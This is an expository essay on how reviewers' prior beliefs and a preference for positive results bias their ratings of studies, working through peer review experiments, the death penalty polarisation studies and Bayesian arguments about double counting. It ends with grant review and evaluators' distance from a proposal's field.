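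Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested the preference for positive results in medicine. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each refereed one of two versions of a manuscript about a fictitious trial. The trial tested whether patients who had received antibiotics before a joint replacement or spinal operation should have them for another 24 hours afterwards. In one version, one treatment did better, and in the other, there was no clear difference. The manuscripts were otherwise the same, including five errors the researchers had planted.

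Reviewers gave the methods an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Both groups missed most of the errors, but reviewers of the positive version found fewer, with an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85. This resembles the pattern with Mahoney's typing error, but in a much larger sample and with errors that the researchers planted on purpose.

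Science News' *Journal bias* reports that 98% of reviewers at the first journal recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 71% for the other version. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Seth Leopold, who led the team, said that surgeons were still debating which treatment to use and that either result would have been equally relevant to patients. That makes it less likely that the reviewers strongly favoured one treatment. But the design could not show what they expected, and if most of them thought one treatment was better, the positive version may also have agreed with their prior beliefs. Separating a preference for positive results from a preference for expected ones requires varying both the result and what readers have reason to expect.

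In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) had 480 economists each read four short descriptions of studies, based loosely on real ones. Each description reported either a sizeable effect or one near zero (a null result), and the estimate was equally precise in both cases. Some descriptions also included a forecast by experts, who had predicted either a large effect or almost none.

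The economists thought a study with a null result was 14 percentage points less likely to get into a given journal, and they rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. A forecast of no effect did not noticeably reduce the penalty, as it should have if they had been reacting only to surprise. A forecast of a large effect increased the publication penalty by about 6 points, so contradicting expectations also counted against a study. The forecasts made no detectable difference to the quality ratings, although that estimate was imprecise.

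Only 3.4% of the economists Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and the experts' forecasts are not the same as the participants' own prior beliefs. Still, the experiment suggests that people mark down null results even when they have reason to expect them. Some of this is plainly a mistake, because in a further experiment 95 doctoral students and early-career economists rated the precision of null results 1.27 standard deviations lower, although it was identical.

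The preference for positive results varies in strength. The psychologists Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added a fictitious abstract to the real submissions to a conference. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers scored it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant. Elson and his colleagues thought this difference too small to change many decisions. However, their reviewers may have been unusually alert to this bias because the conference organisers supported reforms of scientific practice.

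Outside experiments, *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports no significant difference in publication rates between submitted manuscripts with positive and negative results. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results. The confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with both no preference and almost doubled odds.

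### Refereeing a study without its results

Mahoney suggested that referees might judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results, so that they could not react to an unwelcome finding. He saw a problem with this, since his referees had shown almost no agreement about relevance or methods. He thought that training might increase their agreement, but warned that referees could also agree perfectly because they shared the same biases.

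Journal editors have since tried his suggestion. Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016) quotes one group, who found that referees thought hard about theory and design but that the demand for "significant" results was "very strong and difficult to shake". Referees and authors struggled to accept that a null result might mean a theory was unhelpful, and tended to attribute it to a small sample or poor measurements.

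Referees can also prefer a particular result before they have seen any. One referee who received Mahoney's manuscript without results wrote that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children got worse.

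## Parapsychologists and sceptics rating studies of extrasensory perception

Mahoney had to infer his referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. Koehler used two better methods. In one study he gave participants beliefs about issues he had invented. In the other he wrote to scientists through parapsychological and sceptical organisations, so he knew which side they were likely to take.

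### Beliefs that the experimenter supplied

As MacCoun describes it, Koehler gave nearly 300 advanced graduate students in the sciences either weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research reports with low-quality or high-quality evidence. Some reports agreed with the belief a student had just acquired, and others contradicted it.

Students rated a report's quality higher when it agreed with their new belief, and the difference was larger for those with strong beliefs. This fits later research on existing opinions. According to MacCoun, people with extreme attitudes reliably favour evidence for their own side, but experimenters have had trouble finding the effect in people with moderate views.

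The issues were invented, so nobody's career or politics could depend on the answer. MacCoun distinguishes "hot" biases, in which a person wants a certain outcome, from "cold" ones, which occur even when the person is trying to be accurate and does not care about the outcome. Koehler's students had little reason to care, so their bias was probably mostly cold. However, the role of belief strength does not show whether they made a mistake, because a contrary result surprises a firm believer more, and Stanovich's argument about surprising data would also imply a larger effect in that case.

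In both of Koehler's studies, evaluators' prior beliefs affected their general evaluations of a report more than their specific, analytical judgements. An evaluator asked "How good is this study?" can therefore favour a welcome result more easily than one asked whether the researchers assigned participants at random.

Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, writes that the lower scores for contrary reports also did not come from harsh criticism. She recounts Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study was done correctly when they agree with its result, and become sceptical when they disagree. Edwards and Smith's students, by contrast, wrote more refutations when they disagreed. If a reader can lower a score without naming more faults, an editor can't detect the bias by looking for unfair criticisms.

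*The Theory-Ladenness of Data* also reports an experiment that created beliefs in its participants. One group read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another read evidence that they were warm-blooded, and both came to believe strongly in the theory they had read about. Everyone then saw the same data, which supported one theory and contradicted the other. People found the data more believable when they fitted their theory. This result is less troubling than Koehler's because participants rated how believable the data were, which a prior belief can legitimately influence, rather than how good the research was.

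### Two camps and one telepathy experiment

For his survey of scientists, Koehler made up a report of a ganzfeld experiment, the best-known type of telepathy test. A "receiver" relaxes in mild sensory deprivation while a "sender" in another room concentrates on a picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick it out from a set, usually of four, so guessing alone would be right a quarter of the time.

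*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a post on a parapsychology blog, describes the survey. Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. The report came in four versions, with good or bad methods and positive or negative results. The good and bad methods differed in how the experimenters chose pictures at random, how they kept sender and receiver apart, and whether the judges knew which picture was the right one. A receiver who can hear the sender, or a judge who knows the answer, can produce scores above chance without telepathy. Some parapsychologists instead received a version with good or bad methods and no results. The scientists answered nine questions on seven-point scales and then wrote comments.

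Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to reports whose results matched their beliefs. A general preference for positive results would not explain this pattern, because it would lead both groups to favour the report in which telepathy worked. Koehler could compare the groups because they rated identical reports.

MacCoun calls it intriguing that the effect was stronger among the "hard-nosed" sceptics than among the parapsychologists. But *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* reports that the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), which misses the usual standard of 0.05. The groups were also small, with only about ten sceptics and a dozen parapsychologists reading each version if the replies were spread evenly.

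Even a reliable difference between the camps would be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parapsychologists give the positive report 4.5 and the negative one 4.0, while sceptics give them 3.0 and 4.5. The agreement effect is then 0.5 points for parapsychologists and 1.5 for sceptics, but the negative report also averages half a point higher across the two camps (4.25 against 3.75). These ratings fit two explanations. The sceptics may be more biased, or everyone may find a negative report slightly easier to trust, which would enlarge the sceptics' effect and shrink the parapsychologists'. Having some sceptics rate a report without results would have shown whether sceptics were marking the positive report down or the negative one up, but only parapsychologists received such reports.

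The written comments did not follow the scores closely. Most were negative, and the well-designed experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one. Sceptics criticised the good version less than the bad one, whereas parapsychologists criticised both equally. The blogger suggests that sceptics who had given a low score may have been unable to justify it in detail. This guess fits Kaplan's description of the graduate students. The blogger also says that reading Koehler was one reason for relying less on second-hand commentaries, and the same caution applies to these figures.

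Scientists do not appear to approve of judging research in this way. MacCoun lists norms that the sociologist Robert Merton formulated for science, including judging work by impersonal criteria and setting aside personal prejudice, and notes that Koehler presents evidence that scientists endorse such norms. So when scientists give unwelcome results lower marks, they probably do not do so deliberately.

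### Students questioning an actual telepathy study

Kaplan interviewed ten undergraduates to see how they looked for faults in studies. All ten had recently done well on hypothesis testing in an introductory statistics course. They discussed a trial of a heart medicine, a trial of a healthy diet, and a summary of a real ganzfeld study by Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton. In that study, receivers did better than chance when the target was a film clip but not when it was a still picture.

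No student brought up the design of the medicine or diet trial unprompted. Nearly all found something unbelievable in the telepathy study, and they tended to look for problems in its design. Two students who believed in extrasensory perception objected to the part that had found nothing, saying that inexperienced receivers might have diluted the results.

Students who did not believe in extrasensory perception mostly complained that receivers had only four targets to choose from. One suggested 30. Kaplan calculated that with 30 targets and 450 trials, chance alone would produce about 15 correct answers, and 28 correct answers, or 6%, would be as statistically significant as the published result. Yet some students said they would need success rates of 45% to 95%. Using 30 targets would therefore probably not have convinced them, so the number of targets was unlikely to be the real source of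 their doubt.

Kaplan presents this as a small pilot study, and nobody read a version with the results reversed. A telepathy experiment differs from a diet trial in many ways besides believability, including how familiar its design is. But believers criticised the result that went against them, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the whole explanation.

### Psychologists and horoscopes

In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) tested a much larger group of professionals, 711 psychologists, in an online experiment. The psychologists answered questions, including some about their belief in astrology, and each evaluated a short abstract. Each abstract described an attempt to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or being willing to share money. The predictions came either from people's horoscopes or from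 the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and conscientiousness.

The abstracts also varied in outcome. When astrology succeeded, the main parts of the horoscope predicted 15 of the 40 behaviours. When it failed, they predicted 2, which is exactly how many one would expect to reach the 5% significance level by luck. Finally, the abstracts had three levels of quality, and for astrology these looked as follows:

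| Quality | Students in the study | Astrologers making the predictions | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 187 | 3, who largely agreed | Main and minor parts of the horoscope, allowing for sex |
| Medium | 47 | 1 | Main and minor parts of the horoscope |
| Low | 27 | 1 | Main parts only, one at a time |

Each psychologist saw one of 12 abstracts, which covered every combination of two topics, two outcomes and three levels of quality. The researchers combined ratings on eight scales into a quality score and an appropriateness score.

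The psychologists tended to rate the astrology research as better when astrology failed. A general liking for positive results, which may have influenced the orthopaedic reviewers, would have had the opposite effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a study's agreement with evaluators' expectations affects their ratings, separately from whether the study finds an effect. It is weaker evidence that the influence is large, since with 711 people even a small difference can be statistically significant.

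The experimenters did not quite manage to change the study's outcome without also changing how carefully done it looked. With 27 students, a correlation needs to be about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level, but the low-quality abstracts label correlations as small as 0.23 as significant. This clearly happens five times in the version where astrology succeeds and twice in the version where it fails. Few people would check such figures in a short abstract, but someone who did would have slightly more reason to mark down the successful version.

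### The same reader before and after seeing the results

When one group reads a welcome result and another reads an unwelcome one, their ratings could differ because the first group raised its ratings, the second lowered its ratings, or both. Masnick and Zimmerman (2007), in *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, could separate these effects because they had each person rate the same methods twice.

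They asked 94 undergraduates to choose whether direct instruction or discovery learning, in which pupils work things out for themselves, is more effective. The students all read the same one-page description of an experiment comparing the two and rated its methods, design, participants and measures on seven-point scales. They were then told which kind of teaching had worked better in the experiment. After rating how obvious, important and interesting this conclusion was, they rated the methods and the other features again.

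Students whose choice had won raised their ratings of the methods, and students whose choice had lost lowered them. The difference was highly significant (F(1,90) = 13.3) and accounts for about 13% of the variation in how much students changed their ratings, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. Ratings of the design followed a similar pattern, as did ratings of the participants and measures, but the pattern was not significant for the last two. The methods had not changed between the two ratings, and because each student was compared with themselves, harsher raters in one group can't explain the result.

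Some students also read an explanation of why the winning method worked better. The explanation made a welcome result seem more obvious and an unwelcome one less obvious, but had no detectable effect on how they judged the study's methods. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009) report in their fuller account, *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, that students also found a result more important and interesting when it confirmed their belief. Explaining a surprising finding to sceptical readers may therefore not improve their opinion of the study's methods.

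The students may not have had much of an opinion before the experimenters made them choose. Masnick and Zimmerman think the choice itself may have committed the students to a side, and that they then tried to be consistent. If so, the experiment is more like Koehler's study of invented issues than his survey of parapsychologists and sceptics. It would still be relevant to reviewers who say what they expect to find before they read a paper.

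### Training and experience

More recent experiments have mostly found that prior beliefs influence trained readers too, but they differ on whether experience reduces this influence. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two virtually identical abstracts. Half read about a neuroscience study and half about a parapsychology study. Those who read the neuroscience version thought the findings were stronger, more valid and more reliable.

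Among readers of the parapsychology version, those who scored higher on a scale of "transcendentalism", which covers paranormal beliefs and experiences as well as views about consciousness and reality, rated the abstract higher. The experimenters changed the field but not the results, so this does not directly test the agreement effect. A reader could reasonably trust a finding less because of its field's poor record, but that record does not make the reported findings weaker.

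Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, compared the two groups directly, using hypothetical results that varied in design and strength. Beliefs about the hypotheses influenced both groups' evaluations, especially the scientists'. Everyone recognised weak results from correlational studies, yet only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised weak results from experiments. Similarly, in the syllogism experiments, more able students were more accurate overall but still checked believable conclusions less well. Doebel and Hassani's findings are best treated as provisional, because they have been reported only briefly, in a conference poster.

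Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, found signs of the opposite pattern among 623 biology researchers. They showed the researchers scatterplots of ambiguous relationships and changed only the labels, so that the same points could show either an expected or an unexpected relationship. Expectations influenced how the researchers read the graphs, but had less influence on the more experienced.

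The difference may be due to the tasks. A biologist looking at a scatterplot can see every data point, whereas a psychologist reading a summary of a study has to imagine much of what happened, and more experienced psychologists have more expectations with which to fill the gaps. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

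## Death penalty studies read by both sides, and whether marking down unwelcome evidence is an error

Mahoney recorded how referees rated a study, but not whether reading it changed their minds about rewards. A low rating does less harm if the reader's opinion still moves as far as the study warrants. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, asked people both to rate the studies they read and to report how their opinions had changed. The two students' opposite remarks about the choice of states come from this experiment.

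### The death penalty experiment

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half for the death penalty and half against. A student's opinions were consistent if their attitude to the death penalty matched their belief about whether it deters murder and their impression of which side the existing research supported.

All 48 students read about two invented studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method was paired with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings. For each study, students first read a short card with the result and then a longer account of the method, including critics' objections. They rated how well the study was conducted, how convincing it was,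 and how much their views had changed, all on scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people, whom they had recruited online in 2014, and obtained much the same pattern:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
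| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

In both years, each side gave higher marks to the study it agreed with. After reading both, each side also reported moving further towards its own position. Lord and colleagues concluded that showing opposing camps the same evidence may increase their disagreement, which they called attitude polarisation.

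### Whether the two sides really moved apart

The table shows people's own estimates of how much their views had changed. A person who has just written an essay defending their view may feel more committed to it but give the same answer as before to "Does capital punishment reduce crime?" Later researchers therefore asked for people's opinions before and after the reading and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change in this way has found polarisation.

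Guess and Coppock consider another flaw more serious. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. In their full experiment, they randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence, however the change was measured. People can therefore mark a study down and still be somewhat persuaded by it.

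Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion with 124 students and six topics, including animal testing and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments for a policy on one topic, six against a policy on another, and three of each on a third. The more strongly students supported a policy, the higher they rated the arguments for it and the lower they rated those against. But on average, their opinions still moved towards a policy after they read arguments for it, moved away after they read arguments against it, and did not change after the mixed set. Students with strong convictions changed their opinions no more on topics they had read about than on topics they had not.

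Other researchers have found some polarisation. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported it for affirmative action and gun control, especially among people with the strongest prior attitudes. Participants chose the sources of some of the arguments, so people on opposite sides did not always read the same evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and settled on a view. They found the first kind of change after mixed evidence, but not often.

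The biased ratings are therefore much better established than the growing disagreement. It is still possible that the ratings themselves were mistakes.

### An unexpected result as evidence of a faulty method

Stanovich defends the agreement effect by arguing that a surprising result is a reason to suspect its source. We can check this argument with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a study's method has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable method always shows the truth, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. Before the study, one reader gave the hypothesis a probability of .9 and another gave it .1. The study then supports the hypothesis.

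If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a positive result is .75, made up of .5 from the chance that the method is reliable and .25 from the chance that it is unreliable but the coin lands the right way. If the hypothesis is false, only the coin can produce a positive result, so the probability is .25. The believer therefore expected a positive result with probability .9 × .75 + .1 × .25 = .70. Of this, .45 comes from cases in which the method is reliable, so the believer should now rate its reliability at .45/.70, or .64. The doubter expected a positive result with probability .30, of which only .05 comes from a reliable method, and should rate its reliability at .17. In general, a reader whose prior belief is h should rate the reliability at

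$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{h}{h + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

Both readers saw the same study and reasoned correctly, yet one rates its method almost four times as likely to be sound as the other does. In this example, good reasoning produces the agreement effect.

The doubter's belief in the hypothesis should still rise. A positive result is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true (.75) as if it is false (.25), and this ratio is the same for both readers. Multiplying the doubter's odds of 1 to 9 by three gives 3 to 9, which raises the probability from .10 to .25.

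| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief in the hypothesis | .90 | .10 |
| Reliability of the method, before the result | .50 | .50 |
| Reliability of the method, after a positive result | .64 | .17 |
| Belief in the hypothesis, after a positive result | .96 | .25 |
| Belief if the reader also applies the new reliability | .98 | .13 |

The last row shows the error. A doubter who has lowered the reliability to .17 may then use that figure to decide how much the study should count. For a method with reliability r, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 when r is .5 but only 1.4 when r is .17. Using 1.4 raises the doubter's belief to about .13. The doubter lowered the reliability only because they already disbelieved the hypothesis, so using the lowered figure counts the prior twice. The believer makes the same mistake in the other direction and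 ends up slightly too confident.

Double counting is enough to polarise readers of mixed evidence. Suppose each reader sees one positive and one negative study, with separate methods that each have a 50% chance of being reliable. The likelihood ratios are 3 and ⅓, so they cancel, and neither reader's belief should change. But if each reader first adjusts the two reliabilities by their prior belief and then uses the adjusted figures to update that belief, the believer moves from .90 to about .97 and the doubter from .10 to about .03. Readers may rate the two studies differently whether or not they double count, so an experimenter has to measure their beliefs as well as their ratings to detect it.

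The defence depends on the reader being unsure about the method, so it is weaker when the method is described in detail. If the two readers had started out 95% confident in the method, they should have rated its reliability at .97 and .79 after the positive result, a much smaller gap. The defence also does not cover details that the description gives, such as how the researchers chose their states.

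Koehler compared the agreement effect with experiments in which people rated medical and financial decisions higher when the outcomes were good. By the same reasoning, a patient's recovery is some evidence that the surgeon was right to operate if an observer does not know what the surgeon knew, but it is no evidence if the observer does.

### Dismissing evidence and examining it more closely

Lord and colleagues saw "no real quarrel" with treating studies that fit one's expectations as better or more informative. They thought people were open to criticism only if they had held their initial convictions more strongly than their evidence justified.

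Lord and colleagues would allow people to give less weight to evidence against their beliefs, but not to ignore it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, objects that this would permit a mild form of dogmatism. A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder concludes that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading and can be ignored. This argument fails because the new evidence may leave the person no longer justified in that belief. Kelly objects to the milder rule because the order in which a person receives the same evidence should make no difference, and under this rule it does.

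In the coin-toss example, a reader with no opinion starts with a prior belief of .5 and double counts each study as it arrives. If the positive study comes first, their belief rises to .75, they distrust the negative study that follows, and they finish at .60. If the negative study comes first, they finish at .40. A reader who uses the correct ratios finishes at .50 either way, even though they rate the second study's method as less reliable than the first's. So Lord and colleagues are right that readers can rate an unexpected study lower, but Kelly is right that its result should not count for less.

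Kelly does not think that most people are dogmatists, because they usually think harder about unwelcome evidence, as Edwards and Smith's reading times suggest. He defends much of this extra effort. If Socrates argues that humans have immortal souls, Cebes cannot reject the argument simply because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him look harder and he finds an ambiguity, the ambiguity is a good reason to reject the argument, whatever made him look. Kelly thinks the same holds for flaws in a statistical study and for alternative explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the death penalty is more likely than a supporter to look for some other difference between the two states, and anyone who has thought of a plausible one should treat the figures as weaker evidence that the death penalty deters murder.

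Kelly compares this with how scientists work. They spend far more effort on observations their theory cannot explain than on those it can, and few people call this unreasonable. He also separates how much effort to spend on a piece of evidence, which can depend on practical matters such as having a flight to catch, from what to believe afterwards. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a paper on his argument, holds that Kelly's view commits him to calling the uneven effort rational as well.

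His defence covers only people who do not know that they search unevenly, and who can therefore reasonably believe what their evidence supports. Uneven searching leaves a person with a biased sample of the flaws and alternative explanations that exist, so someone who knows about this tendency should become less confident of the views that have probably benefited from it. This applies to referees and editors who have read about disconfirmation bias. The 10 referees who reported the mistake in Mahoney's unfavourable manuscript were right to do so, but an editor who knows how referees search should want the favourable version checked just as thoroughly.

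Kelly's account fits the 1979 experiment only partly. The students received written objections to both studies, so their ratings must have differed partly because they gave different weight to the same objections, and not only because they found different flaws. Kelly also treats polarisation as well confirmed, but the later experiments that measured opinions directly have weakened that premise.

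### When the same evidence should push people apart

If two people disagree about a hypothesis but agree on how probable the data would be if it were true and if it were false, they share a likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the data then cannot make one of them more confident in the hypothesis and the other less confident. In the coin-toss example, the positive study raises both the believer's and the doubter's confidence.

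*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this changes when people also disagree about something else that affects the data. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions from the same board about who is the better player.

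For the death penalty experiment, they suggest that readers may differ about what most experts believe. In their model, studies find the truth 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct. If the consensus is wrong, the researchers' biases pull against the truth and studies are right only half the time. Two conflicting studies are therefore a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice gives deterrence a probability of .80 and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. Evidence that the experts are wrong therefore supports her view, and her belief should rise to about .88. Bob gives deterrence a probability of .20 and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe in it, so his belief should fall to about .12.

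This depends heavily on what Alice thinks of the experts. If she thought there was an 80% chance that they agreed with her, the same two studies should lower her belief to about .69. Lord and colleagues chose students who thought the existing research supported their view, so the first version of Alice is a poor model of them. Jern and colleagues offer a second model that avoids this problem. In it, the death penalty may have a very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong effect, and one study points to a very weak effect while the other points to a very strong one. Together the studies make the middle values improbable, so a reader who already thought a very strong effect much more likely than a very weak one becomes more confident that the death penalty works.

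Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results do not prove irrationality, because the experimenters never ruled out assumptions like those in the two models. They do not claim that either model describes what the students were thinking. When they picked the probabilities in models of this kind at random, between about 5% and 12% of the models produced divergence, so rational divergence is possible but uncommon. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that polarisation is compatible with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

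Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people's beliefs ought to diverge. They told 314 American adults about a patient with one of four fictitious diseases, two in each of two families, and showed them how common each disease was. Two contradictory test results then each named a disease from a different family. In the condition designed to produce divergence, one result named the more common disease in the more common family, and the other named the rarer disease in the rarer family. Together, the results should have strengthened people's initial guess, from 65% to 83% if they had judged the starting odds correctly.

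About 45% of people in this condition became more certain, compared with 31% in a control group whose test results named only the two families. But the average change in certainty was almost the same in both groups. Gelpí and colleagues found that a model of someone who keeps only two possibilities in mind at a time fitted the answers better than the ideal model. The participants had no personal stake in the answer, and they polarised less than they should have.

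Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, objects more generally that, on the standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict must be irrational, even when they have the differing background beliefs that Jern and colleagues describe. In the coin-toss example, before the study comes out, the doubter sees a 30% chance of a positive result, which would raise their belief to .25, and a 70% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about .04. The weighted average of these two beliefs is .10, the doubter's present belief. Someone who reasons this way cannot expect the evidence to make them more convinced of what they already think. Jern and colleagues' models therefore cannot justify the response of a person who notices that balanced reading strengthens their opinion every time. Dorst himself thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to reject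 some of the standard assumptions to defend this.

### The beliefs of the person who ran the study

Readers may also consider what the researchers believed. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, imagines two scientists who each report an experiment supporting theory A. Alex has argued for A for years, and Bea has argued for its rival, B. Eidels thinks it seems unfair to give Bea's result more weight if both worked with the same rigour, but he also finds something compelling in her reporting it, and he leaves the question open.

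A small change to the coin-toss example suggests an answer. Suppose that an unreliable study supports its author's view 80% of the time instead of 50%. Bea's result for A then has a likelihood ratio of 6 (.6 if A is true, .1 if it is false), and Alex's has a ratio of 2.25 (.9 against .4). Bea's result should count for more, and readers can conclude this without using their own opinion of A, so there is no double counting. If the scientists' hopes don't affect even unreliable studies, both ratios are 3 and the results deserve equal weight.

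To use this reasoning, a reader has to know what researchers believed before they saw their data. Eidels describes one project that recorded these beliefs. Ten laboratories repeated an experiment by Daryl Bem, who had reported that people guessed the position of a hidden erotic picture correctly 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The investigators first filled in a questionnaire on their belief in the paranormal. Over 37,836 trials, their participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

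### How far scientists change their minds

Evidence suggests that scientists do change their minds, though not far enough. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied 1,096 psychologists who read summaries of findings that several laboratories were about to test again. For each finding, the psychologists estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, then estimated both again after learning the replication results. Some also predicted how they would respond to possible results.

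The psychologists' beliefs moved considerably toward the replication results, about as far as they had predicted, but less than Bayesian updating would require of someone who trusted the results. They did not become more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their earlier opinion, and those personally invested in a finding did not resist the evidence more than others.

McDiarmid's participants changed their beliefs too little after both welcome and unwelcome replications. Double counting would instead make a psychologist react too little to an unwelcome replication and too strongly to a welcome one, as the believer in the coin-toss example does. A general reluctance to change one's mind would explain the participants' responses, as would a moderate distrust of all replications, which may be reasonable. In the example, a psychologist who is 90% sure of an effect should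 fall to 75% after a failed replication with a 50% chance of being reliable, but only to 86% if that chance is 20%.

Other studies also found that researchers' beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* reports that psychologists' belief in a theory rose with the number of significant results among four replications. In a project described in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, many teams analysed the same data on whether religious people report greater well-being. Before the analysis, 74% of the teams thought the link likely, and afterwards 95% did. Some 10% came to find it less plausible, and 45% did not change their rating, though the scale had only four steps and some teams had started at the top and could not go higher.

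The order in which people read studies may still influence them, but not always in the way double counting implies. Someone who double counts gives the first study the most weight, whereas Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, found that people who read a series of studies gave the most weight to the latest.

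## Grant reviewers judging research proposals before there is evidence

Reviewers of research proposals read about a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, then score how worthwhile the project would be. They have no results yet, whereas the psychologists in McDiarmid's study could compare their beliefs with replication results. Proposal review is the closest that human evaluators regularly come to rating untested hypotheses.

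Reviewers of the same grant proposal often give it very different scores, and those scores have little or no relationship with later publications and citations, according to research summarised in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). Panels may be able to separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but they have more trouble ranking the best. On average, the best rejected proposals do as well on these measures as the accepted ones. With so little else to settle a disagreement, reviewers' existing views could make a large difference.

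### Favouring one's own school of thought

Critics of grant review used to complain mainly about an old boys' network, in which reviewers help people they know. The sociologists Travis and Collins observed grant committees of Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. In 1991 they argued that a more interesting and worrying problem was cognitive particularism, in which reviewers favour proposals from their own school of thought.

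Reviewers who favour their friends' proposals need not affect the overall direction of science, because those friends may hold all sorts of views. But if reviewers favour their own school of thought, a rival school may run out of money before anyone has tested its hypotheses.

Testing this claim requires knowing what reviewers believe, but most researchers have instead measured how close a proposal is to the reviewer's own work. For example, a reviewer might have spent years using opinion surveys to argue that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Any proposal about immigration and the welfare state is close to her work in topic, and one that uses opinion surveys is also close in method. But a proposal matches her beliefs only if the applicant expects immigration to weaken support.

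Researchers usually measure how close reviewers are to applicants by shared keywords, by citations or, as in *Measuring the match between evaluators and evaluees* (2016), by how often the two groups publish in the same or similar journals. On all these measures, a reviewer may be as close to an applicant who opposes her views as to one who shares them.

### Evaluators who were harsher on their own field

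Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on endocrine (hormonal) diseases. This first round was essentially a call for hypotheses, with proposals of only about six pages. The 12 best won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in grants.

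The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as evaluators, about a third of whom had published on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned each evaluator 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal's likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10.

The researchers hired a librarian to assign the proposals the standard keywords used for medical papers. They measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing its keywords with those on the evaluator's publications.

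The evaluators closest to a proposal's area gave it the lowest scores, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators favoured their own area. Scores rose steadily with distance, and most individual evaluators showed this tendency. The most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 1.1 points higher than the closest, or about 0.9 points higher when the researchers also allowed for some evaluators being more generous than others.

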